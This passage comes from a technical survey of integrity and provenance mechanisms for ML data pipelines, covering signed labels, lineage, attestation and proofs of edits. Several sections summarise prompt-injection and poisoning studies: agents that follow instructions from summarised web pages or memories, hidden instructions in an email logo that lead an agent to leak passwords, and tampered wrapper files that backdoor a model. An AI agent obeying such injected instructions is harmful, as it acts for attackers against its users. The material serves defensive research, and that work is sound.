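Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the agent had to read a file and make the payment it described. The attacker had replaced the contents of the file, and the model's plan had endorsed them. The proof does not guarantee integrity once a program has endorsed bad data. Turning off endorsement blocks this attack, but also prevents the agent from doing the task with a genuine file. With endorsement off, one model, Qwen3.7-plus, completed 62.5% of tasks when there was no attack, down from 75%.

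### Signatures alone and signatures with lineage

An agent's memory can outlast the program that tracked its labels. Fides discards its labels at the end of a run. Flowsh keeps them with files, and *SPA* (2026), another system for agents, keeps them with stored results for use in later queries. These stored labels need protection from editing, as do the labels of saved pictures in Section 3.

Signing each memory does not protect an agent against malicious instructions that it has copied into its own notes. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page, writes a summary that contains the page's instructions, and signs it with the agent's own key. The signature is valid because the agent did write the summary. Weeks later, the agent retrieves the summary as one of its own notes and may follow the instructions.

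*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds lineage to the signature. For each memory, the system records the text, the writer, a trust level, hashes of the original data and of the model's context, and a list of parents, meaning the earlier entries that were in the context. The writer signs the whole record, and the system adds it to a hash tree so that nobody can delete it without being detected. When the agent retrieves a memory, MemLineage checks the signature and the tree, then attaches the trust level to the text. Before a sensitive action such as a payment, it checks the trust levels of the memories that led to that action.

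#### The propagation rule

MemLineage has four trust levels, from 0 for trusted data to 3 for data from outside. Higher numbers mean less trust, the reverse of `apply`, so the rule takes a maximum instead of a minimum:

trust(c) = max of trust(p) over all parents p with w(p, c) > τ

Here c is the new memory, and w(p, c) is a weight between 0 and 1 that estimates how much parent p influenced it. Parents with weights at or below the threshold τ are ignored. Suppose a summary has two parents, a user's note at level 0 with weight 0.8 and a web page at level 3 with weight 0.5. The summary gets level 3 if the threshold is 0.3, but level 0 if the threshold is 0.6, because the web page is then ignored.

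The simplest setting gives every entry in the context a weight of 1, which is equivalent to the safe rule. MemLineage can instead use a second language model to score each parent, or take the weights from the attention values of the model that wrote the memory. Ouyang and Hou did not evaluate the attention method.

#### Three attacks on memory

Ouyang and Hou compared three defences against three attacks. A 1 in the table means that the attack succeeded.

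| Defence | Memory from an unknown writer | Bad memory signed by the agent | Bad web text that the agent summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Signatures and lineage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Signatures stopped the first attack because the writer had no registered key. In the other two attacks, the agent itself had signed the memory, so only the record of the memory's parents showed that the content came from outside.

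These tests followed fixed scripts without a real language model, so the figures don't estimate how often an attack would work. MemLineage gave every parent a weight of 1, so the zeros are evidence for combining signatures with the safe rule, but they don't show that a pipeline can safely ignore parents with low weights.

In trials with real models, an agent summarised an outside document in one session and used the summary in another. Without a defence, the agent carried out the sensitive action in 5 of 20 trials with gpt-5.3-codex and 2 of 10 with gpt-5.4-mini. MemLineage reduced both figures to zero, but with so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals still allow true rates of up to 16% and 28%, respectively. A third model, gpt-5.2, never attempted the action, even without a defence.

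Ouyang and Hou also tried six combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking set, using an agent they had told to trust instructions in tool results. All six attacks succeeded both with no defence and with signatures only, and none succeeded with MemLineage. When the agent had its normal instructions, only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence.

An agent can still use outside data when its lineage is tracked. In another scripted test, MemLineage allowed all four harmless tasks, including answering a question from an untrusted document. It can also check each part of an action separately, so a trusted bill can supply the recipient of a payment even if untrusted notes are in the same context. In 13 cases that mixed trusted and untrusted data, checking the parts separately recovered the intended action in nine and blocked every value the attacker had supplied. A check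 with one label for the whole context didn't recover the intended action in any of the 13.

Signing and checking added less than a millisecond per operation. Scoring parents with a second language model would add a model call for every memory written.

#### How long chains affect the threshold

A higher threshold gives weaker protection, because more parents fall below it. The risk grows when an agent summarises its own summaries. Ouyang and Hou model this with weights that shrink at each step:

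weight at step k = 0.9 × 0.7^(k−1)

The untrusted label persists through K steps only if the weight at every step exceeds the threshold. The last weight is the smallest, so the threshold has to be below 0.9 × 0.7^(K−1).

| Steps from the outside source | Threshold must be below |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.441 |
| 5 | 0.216 |
| 10 | 0.036 |

Ouyang and Hou recommend a threshold of at most 0.30 for three steps and 0.10 for five, the highest values they tested that are below the formula's limits. They also write that a test with a single step would suggest 0.30, but the formula allows any threshold below 0.9 for one step, and the label survives at 0.50 in their own results.

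The weights come from a script, so the table shows how the rule behaves, but not which threshold is safe for a real model. Real scores might fall faster or vary between texts. If every parent has a weight of 1, any threshold below 1 works for a chain of any length, but the rule then marks more memories as untrusted.

#### When no parent counts

MemLineage marks the new memory as trusted if no parent's weight exceeds the threshold. This is a form of negative labelling, so an attacker only has to hide the evidence of influence to get the memory marked as trusted.

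Ouyang and Hou tested three ways in which this could happen, and all three got past the default settings:

- The agent saved a memory without recording its untrusted parent.
- The untrusted parent had a weight of only 0.20, below the threshold of 0.3.
- After five summaries, the weight had fallen to 0.22, also below 0.3.

Stricter settings blocked all three. They block sensitive actions based on memories without parents, count any parent with a weight above zero, and lower the threshold for longer chains. The first setting also blocked one of the four harmless tasks, in which a user had directly saved an instruction to send an email.

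That setting would cause less trouble in the caption pipeline. Every caption should have at least the photographer's notes as a parent, so a caption with no parents indicates a fault. The pipeline can reject it and ask the model for another. The team could also give every parent a weight of 1 and keep web pages out of the context when it needs a trusted caption.

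## Comparing and combining labels with cryptographic checks

MemLineage stopped all three memory attacks only when it combined signatures with lineage. Other cryptographic checks could support the photo pipeline's labels, from a hash of each file to a mathematical proof that someone cropped a photo correctly. Some of them protect data that a label can't, but most miss something a label would catch.

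### Hashes and Merkle trees

A Merkle tree lets anyone check a single photo without needing the hashes of all the others, as they would if the photo team signed a plain list of hashes. The team hashes each photo, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one top hash remains, which it signs. For 10,000 photos this takes 14 rounds, so 14 hashes (448 bytes) are enough to show that a photo belongs under the signed top hash. If the team replaces a photo, it has to recompute only the hashes from that photo up to the top.

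*Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) applies signed hashes to a whole training project. Its service, VAMP, stores a signed manifest for each dataset, software component and finished model. The manifest for a small dataset can contain a single hash. For a large dataset, it can contain a hash for each fixed-length piece, so a server can check the pieces in parallel or as they arrive.

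The signature matters as much as the hash, because an attacker who can edit the website hosting a dataset can replace both the data and an unsigned hash. Stokes and colleagues note that public training data rarely comes with more than an MD5 hash on a website. Attackers can also create two different files with the same MD5 hash.

VAMP assumes that every computer's operating system and software tools are secure. It protects data moving between computers, but it does not protect against an intruder on the server that decodes the photos.

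### Signed datasets and models

Sigstore, a free signing service for software, ties each signature to a login, such as an email account, and records it in a public log. The publisher signs a statement that lists the name and hash of each file. If someone misuses a publisher's account, the publisher can find the unexpected signature in the log.

OpenSSF Model Signing, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, does the same job for the files that make up a model. According to *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025), it needs other tools to record a model's full lineage.

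C2PA attaches a signed manifest to a picture, with statements about its origin and edits. The manifest usually includes a hash of the picture, which stops matching when someone compresses or converts the file. The editing program can sign the new version, but *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that the viewer then has to trust that program. Alternatively, the manifest can use a "soft binding", such as a fingerprint that stays the same when someone compresses the picture, but an attacker may be able to craft a different picture with the same fingerprint.

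*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also describes attacks in which someone replaces a manifest with one containing different statements. A pipeline that accepts any valid signature would accept the new manifest, so it needs a list of acceptable signers.

Even a genuine camera signature is weak evidence that the scene in a photo was real. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) shows a photo of a deepfake, taken with a C2PA camera app, that passed verification. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes adding signed details of how the data travelled from the sensor to the signing code. This would help against false data fed into the phone, but not against a photo of a screen, because the image still reaches the sensor in the normal way.

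A C2PA history with several signers is much like an integrity label. It survives edits, and it is only as reliable as the least reliable program that signed it.

### Files left outside the signature

A signature protects only the files it covers. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) left a model's weights unchanged but altered a settings file and the wrapper, a script that prepares the prompt and formats the answer. The wrapper contained a hidden marker, and the settings file contained two hashes. When both hashes matched, the wrapper added text to the model's answer. Someone who inspected either file alone would have had trouble seeing the purpose of the changes.

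Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 91% to 100% of cases on five recent models. When Sigstore covered the model but not the two altered files, the attack still succeeded in 75% to 82%. Because the signature did not cover those files, it probably caused little of the reduction. Arif and colleagues attribute results below 100% to differences in how each test displayed, parsed or filtered the answers.

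Signing the whole bundle blocks the attack only if users insist on the original publisher's signature. Any change to the wrapper or settings breaks that signature, but the attacker in this study is a developer who uploads a modified copy and could sign it too.

The photo pipeline would have the same gap if the manifest listed the photos but not the class-label file or the resizer's settings. The manifest should include a hash of every file that can influence the model's input, and the server should refuse to open any file that isn't listed.

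### Checking data on the GPU

If the server verifies a picture in ordinary memory and then copies it to the GPU, someone can change it in between. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved the check to the GPU. For a dataset, it works like this:

1. The data provider hashes the pixels of each decoded picture, adds up the hashes and signs the total.
2. As each batch arrives in GPU memory, the GPU hashes its pictures and adds them to a running total for that provider.
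3. After the last batch, Sentry compares the running total with the signed one.

Adding the hashes lets the trainer shuffle the data, because the total is the same in any order. Suppose three pictures have the hashes 7, 12 and 5, and totals wrap around at 16. The sum is 24, which wraps around to 8. If an attacker replaces the third picture with one whose hash is 9, the total becomes 12 and the check fails. Each of Sentry's hashes consists of 32 numbers that each wrap around at 65,536.

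The total reveals missing, repeated and altered pictures. It can't reveal a harmful order, such as those used in the data-ordering attacks in Section 2, because every order gives the same total. Hashes also need to be longer when they are summed than when each is used to check a single file, because an attacker who can insert many pictures can search for a combination that adds up to the signed total, which is easier than matching one hash.

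A more practical problem is that the result arrives after the model has trained on the data. If the totals differ, the trainer has to discard the epoch without knowing which picture caused the failure. Sentry can also store a hash for every item, which adds about 6.5% to the storage for CIFAR-10. If the provider signed the list of hashes, the GPU could check each picture before the model reads it.

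The hash Gan and Ghodsi describe covers a picture's pixels. A pipeline should hash the class label together with the pixels, or an attacker could swap labels without changing the total hash. The GPU rotates, crops and resizes the pictures after the check, so the signature doesn't cover those steps.

#### Speed

The table shows how much of the data pipeline's time went into verification, with batches of 32.

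| Dataset | Check on the main processor | Sentry |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 41% | 13% |
| HellaSwag (short texts) | 76% | 5% |

These are shares of different totals, because Sentry's pipeline also does the other processing on the GPU. Overall, the pipeline was up to 27 times faster on the pictures and 10 times faster on the texts. Verifying signatures from 128 providers added 128 milliseconds.

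Sentry can also check models. Hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, took up to 26 seconds on the main processor. The fastest GPU method was 11 to 269 times as fast as the main processor, depending on the model and type of hash.

The picture test used 32-by-32-pixel images, and one of the photo server's small pictures contains 49 times as much data. Sentry can also work with GPUDirect, which loads files from disk straight into GPU memory, but the tests used a compatibility mode in which data still passed through ordinary memory.

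Gan and Ghodsi assume that the computer running the check is secure. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, propose removing part of that assumption by running the check and the model inside one hardware-protected area. They write that faster hashing is available on current hardware, but that tamper-proof checking depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that extends the protected area from the main processor to the GPU.

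### Attested pipelines

Spoczynski and colleagues' Atlas system creates a signed record of every step. Each step runs in a protected virtual machine, whose memory the cloud provider's software can't read or change.

1. Atlas hashes the step's inputs and compares them with known good values in a public log.
2. The step runs, for example by shrinking photos or training a model.
3. Atlas signs a record with the hashes of the inputs and outputs and details of the software. It uses a key created inside the protected area.
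4. The record includes the hashes of the records for the inputs, so a verifier can follow the chain back to the original data.

For the photo pipeline, such a chain would support the approved-derivation claim in Section 2. A verifier could see which decoder and resizer produced a small picture, and from which signed file. Unlike a camera signature, the chain continues through each edit.

In preliminary tests, Atlas added less than 8% to training time, mostly from writing the records. Reusing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. One of the two case studies involved further training BERT, a language model from 2018.

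Atlas doesn't find bugs in the approved code, and it doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels (leaks through effects such as timing). It also relies on honest verifiers and log operators. Spoczynski and colleagues acknowledge that support for attesting GPUs was limited, so the chain could be weakest at the processor that runs the model.

### Proofs that someone applied an approved edit

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the private data behind it. For an edited photo, the statement is that the editor knows an original photo I and a signature σ for which

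Verify(camera key, I, σ) = true and I_T = T(I)

Here T is the edit, such as a crop, and I_T is the published result. The verifier needs the result, the edit, the camera's public key and the proof, but not the original. The editing software doesn't have to be trusted, because it can't create a valid proof for a different edit.

The main problem has been the time and memory needed to create proofs. *ZK-IMG* (2022) reports that PhotoProof, an early system, took 306 seconds to create a proof for a picture of 128 by 128 pixels. ZK-IMG was about 100 times faster. *VerITAS* (Datta, Chen and Boneh) extended the approach to full-size photos, but creating a proof for 30 megapixels required 75 to 120 GB of memory.

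*HyperVerITAS* (Greiner, Mowery and Soni, 2026) made such proofs possible on a laptop. It generated a proof for a crop of a 33-megapixel photo in 6.6 minutes, using 27 GB of memory. On the same laptop, VerITAS ran out of memory above 4 megapixels.

#### How HyperVerITAS describes an edit

HyperVerITAS treats a photo as a long list of numbers and writes an edit as

I_T = A · I + e

For a crop, A is a grid of zeros and ones that selects the pixels to keep, and e is zero. For a conversion to grey, A mixes the three colours and e contains the rounding errors. Two edits of this form combine into one, so a crop followed by a conversion to grey needs only one proof.

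Someone who has the grey picture and every rounding error may be able to rebuild the original colours quite accurately. VerITAS reveals these errors, while HyperVerITAS hides them and proves only that they are small.

The signature causes another difficulty, because proving that a large photo has a particular SHA-256 hash takes too much computation. HyperVerITAS instead uses a simpler hash that multiplies the pixel values by a random grid of numbers. This hash is secure only when the input values are small, so the proof must also show that every colour value lies between 0 and 255. A camera that signs SHA-256 hashes would need new software to work with this system.

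#### Whether the photo server needs proofs

If the time grows in proportion to the number of pixels, a proof for a 12-megapixel photo would take about 2.4 minutes. Proofs for 10,000 such photos would take almost 17 days on one laptop. The prototype also supports only cropping and conversion to grey, although shrinking a photo by averaging its pixels would fit the same formula.

The photo server already has the originals, so an auditor can decode and shrink them again, then compare the results. Proofs are more useful when the verifier isn't allowed to see the original, for instance because a newspaper cropped out a bystander.

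*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (2025) offers signatures that stay valid when cropping is the only edit to an image. Its proofs are smaller and faster than ZK-IMG's, but it doesn't cover scaling or blurring.

Like the approved-derivation claim, a correct proof doesn't rule out a harmful crop or an image-scaling attack.

### Which attacks each mechanism stops

The table compares the mechanisms when the photo pipeline uses each one alone. The server checks signed hashes once, as files arrive. Labels follow the rules of `apply` and `deliver`.

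| Attack | Signed hashes | Labels | Attested steps | Proofs of edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing stored data | Caught in a signed file, whose hash changes. Missed in a decoded copy that nobody signed. | Missed if the old label stays with the edited picture. | Caught, because the next step's input doesn't match the recorded output. | Caught, because the proof doesn't fit the new pixels. |
| Changing memory after the check | Missed, because nobody hashes the picture again. | Missed, because an outside write leaves the label in place. | Partly caught, because the hardware protects the step's memory but may not protect the GPU's. | Missed, because the verifier has already accepted the proof. |
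| Mixing in unsigned data | Caught at entry, but missed if a later step adds the data. | Caught, because the result takes the lowest label among its inputs. | Caught if the verifier compares the recorded inputs with an approved list. | Caught within a picture, because the result no longer matches the approved edit. |
| Making an unapproved edit | Caught, but approved edits fail the same check. | Caught if the edit runs through `apply`, because an unapproved function has a low label. | Caught, because the software's hash isn't on the approved list. | Caught, because the proof covers only the named edit. |
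| Laundering through a derived item | Missed, because the program that wrote a summary can validly sign it. | Caught, because the summary inherits its source's label. | Caught only if the verifier traces the summary's inputs. | Missed, because these systems don't cover text that a language model wrote. |
| Reordering | Missed unless the signed manifest also fixes the order. | Caught if an untrusted input sets the order, but missed if the storage system changes it. | Caught if the record includes the order and its random seed. | Missed, because each proof covers one picture. |
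| Dishonest signer | Missed, because the signature is genuine. | Missed, because the signature check gives the bad photo a trusted label. | Missed, because the record correctly names an accepted signer. | Missed, because the edit of the bad photo was correct. |
| Stolen key | Missed until the owner cancels the key. | Missed at first, but a label that names the camera helps to find the photos later. | Missed at first, but the chain also leads to the affected photos. | Missed, because the thief's photos satisfy the statement. |
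| Compromised host | Caught if the host only stores or forwards files, but missed if it does the checking. | Missed, because the host can write any label. | Mostly caught, because the hardware keeps the operating system out of the step's memory. | Caught if the host only edits photos, but missed if it does the checking. |

Sentry would improve the second cell in the first column because less can happen between a check on the GPU and the model's first read, though it can't remove that gap entirely.

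The methods in the first two columns have different strengths. A verifier can check a signature without trusting the machines between it and the signer. The photo could pass through a hostile network, a stolen disk and a compromised storage server, and the verifier would still detect any change. But after the first edit, the signature can no longer verify the photo. A label survives decoding, resizing and batching, but every machine that carries it must be trustworthy. If a label passes through ten machines and each has an independent 1% chance of being under an attacker's control, there is almost a 10% chance that an attacker could have rewritten it.

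Attestation and proofs reduce this trade-off but have their own limits. An attested chain stays valid after edits without requiring trust in the people who run the servers, but it does require trust in the hardware's manufacturer and the code inside the protected area. A proof requires trust in neither, but it takes minutes per photo and works only for edits that someone has expressed in mathematical form.

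No mechanism in the table detects a dishonest signer, so better cryptography can't replace decisions about whose signatures to accept.

### A combined design

For the photo pipeline, each mechanism can cover the part where it is strongest.

1. **Verify at entry.** The server checks a signed manifest that covers the photos, class labels, settings and code. `load` then gives the verified copies a trusted label.
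2. **Label inside.** `apply` carries the labels through decoding, resizing, joining and batching, where hashes would change anyway.
3. **Hash again where the bytes should stay the same.** This includes saving a decoded picture and reading it back, passing it between processes and copying a batch to the GPU.
4. **Attest the tracker.** The hardware signs a statement about which tracker, decoder and resizer the server loaded.
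5. **Sign labels that leave the machine.** The receiving machine can then check them without trusting the network.

Rehashing the data catches the stale labels in Section 3. At the slowest rate reported for GPT2-XL, 26 seconds for about 8.6 GB, the main processor could hash a 9.6 MB batch of small pictures in about 29 milliseconds. In the Section 5 example, this would increase the data loader's time per batch from 60 to 89 milliseconds. The GPU takes 100 milliseconds per batch, so training wouldn't slow down.

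Attesting the tracker also protects its signing key. As in Atlas, the protected area can create the key itself, and the attestation can link the public key to the tracker's hash. A receiver checks the attestation once and after that needs to check only each label's signature.

#### Sending a label to another machine

Two more functions extend the tracker from Section 3.

```
send(item, receiver):
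    record = (hash(item.value), item.label, item.lineage,
              receiver, next_number())
    return item.value, record, sign(record, tracker_key)

accept(data, record, signature, sender):
    value = private_copy(data)
    if not verify(record, signature, key of sender): fail(value)
    if hash(value) != record.hash: fail(value)
    if record.receiver != this_machine: fail(value)
    if already_seen(sender, record.number): fail(value)
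    return endorse(value, min(record.label, limit for sender))
```

The signature prevents anyone from changing the label in transit. The hash prevents an attacker from attaching one photo's label to another photo, and the receiver's name and the number prevent reuse. The last line limits how much trust each sender can pass on. For example, the receiver may accept class labels from a labelling contractor but label any photo from that contractor as untrusted.

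The idea of sending labels between machines is older than AI agents. In 2008, the DStar system extended HiStar's labels to networks. A program on each machine passed labelled data only to machines that the label's owner had authorised with a signed certificate.

#### Why signing the label isn't enough

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tests signed labels on agents that read email. In the attack, a company logo in an email contains hidden instructions. A tool extracts the hidden text, and one agent passes it to another, which may then send passwords to the attacker. The defence labels the extracted text as untrusted and blocks sensitive actions that depend on it.

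Without a defence, all 24 versions of the attack succeeded. A keyword scanner missed 15. The labels stopped all 24, and so did an ordinary taint tracker with unsigned labels, as long as everything stayed on one system. Two further tests showed what each part of the defence contributed:

- When a hostile agent forged a "trusted" label and sent it to a remote verifier, unsigned labels failed.
- When a hostile agent presented a genuine trusted label from an unrelated file, signed labels failed if the verifier relied on what the agent presented.

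The defence stopped the second attack by keeping its own record of everything that had entered the conversation, in a place the agents couldn't edit. Creating and checking a signed label took about 17 microseconds. Checking the full lineage took longer, up to 6.6 milliseconds for a chain of 1,000 items.

Yocam and colleagues sign labels with HMAC, a hash that includes a secret key. HMAC uses the same key to sign and check a label, so anyone who can check a label can also forge one. That is acceptable within one system, but a photo server that sends labels to another company should use a digital signature.

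A sender can also sign a bad result. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a program that receives a payment to "merchant 9", replaces the name with a bank account number, and signs the new instruction. An attacker who controls the program can substitute their own account number, and the signature will still be valid. The system therefore requires a trusted directory to sign a separate statement that merchant 9 owns the account. In 2,560 simulated attacks, the full system allowed no harmful action, while the best incomplete version allowed one in 65.6% of cases. Checking a full chain took a median of 4.21 milliseconds. Zheng and Yang, who run a security company, built the attacks around the rules their system enforces, so the results test its correctness and don't estimate real-world safety.

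In the photo pipeline, the lineage in `send` can serve as the directory. It lists the signed file and the approved functions, so the receiver can make spot checks like those in Section 4.

#### Signed histories for agents

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, sign each prompt and link the agent's history in a hash chain. After each tool call, the system computes

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ, signature on the tool call, result)

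If someone inserts a message into the hash chain or edits an old one, every later hash changes. However, a malicious web page that the agent fetched through a properly signed tool call passes the chain's check, so the page still needs an untrusted label.

*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) reports an experiment that illustrates the same limit. A checker outside the model rejected all 750 forged, altered, replayed or unsigned records, and the agents deleted no files outside their permitted folders. But when an intermediary held a valid access token, files inside the permitted folder were deleted in 31 of 42 trials. The token established which files the intermediary was allowed to delete, but not whether anyone wanted them deleted.

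### Choosing a signature scheme

Many of these systems use older signature schemes. Sentry signs with ECDSA, and Zheng and Yang use Ed25519. A large enough quantum computer could break both.

FIPS 204 and FIPS 205, the newer standards from Section 1, should resist such attacks. FIPS 204 relies on hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. FIPS 205 relies only on hash functions, but its signatures are larger.

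| Scheme | Smallest signature | Signatures for 10,000 photos |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 0.64 MB |
| FIPS 204 | 2,420 bytes | 24 MB |
| FIPS 205 | 7,856 bytes | 79 MB |

Even the largest total is small compared with the photos, but a camera with a slow processor may take too long to create a FIPS 205 signature. Size and speed hardly matter for a manifest, which needs only one signature.

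Being "post-quantum" is not a sufficient reason to choose a scheme. HAWK, a candidate for a later US standard, was also meant to resist quantum computers. In 2026, Anthropic reported an attack, developed with its Claude Mythos Preview model, that halved HAWK's effective key size, so a key that should have taken about 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take about 2⁶⁴. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) adds that the attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme. *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (Wetmore, 2026) reports that the HAWK team withdrew the scheme from the competition. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, no production system was affected. However, a camera maker that had adopted HAWK early might have had to replace the signing code in every camera.

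Cameras already in use may support only an older signature scheme. The photo team can verify those signatures now, list the photos in a manifest and sign it with FIPS 204 or FIPS 205. It should also record the manifest's hash in a dated public log. If someone breaks the camera's scheme in 2030 and forges a photo with a 2026 date, the forgery won't be in the manifest.

For new signatures, the team can sign each manifest with both an old and a new scheme and require both signatures to be valid, so that an attacker would have to break both schemes. Every record should also name its hash method and signature scheme, so that the team can replace either one without redesigning the pipeline. If a record omits these names, or if `accept` lets the sender choose any scheme, an attacker could use the weakest scheme that the server still supports.
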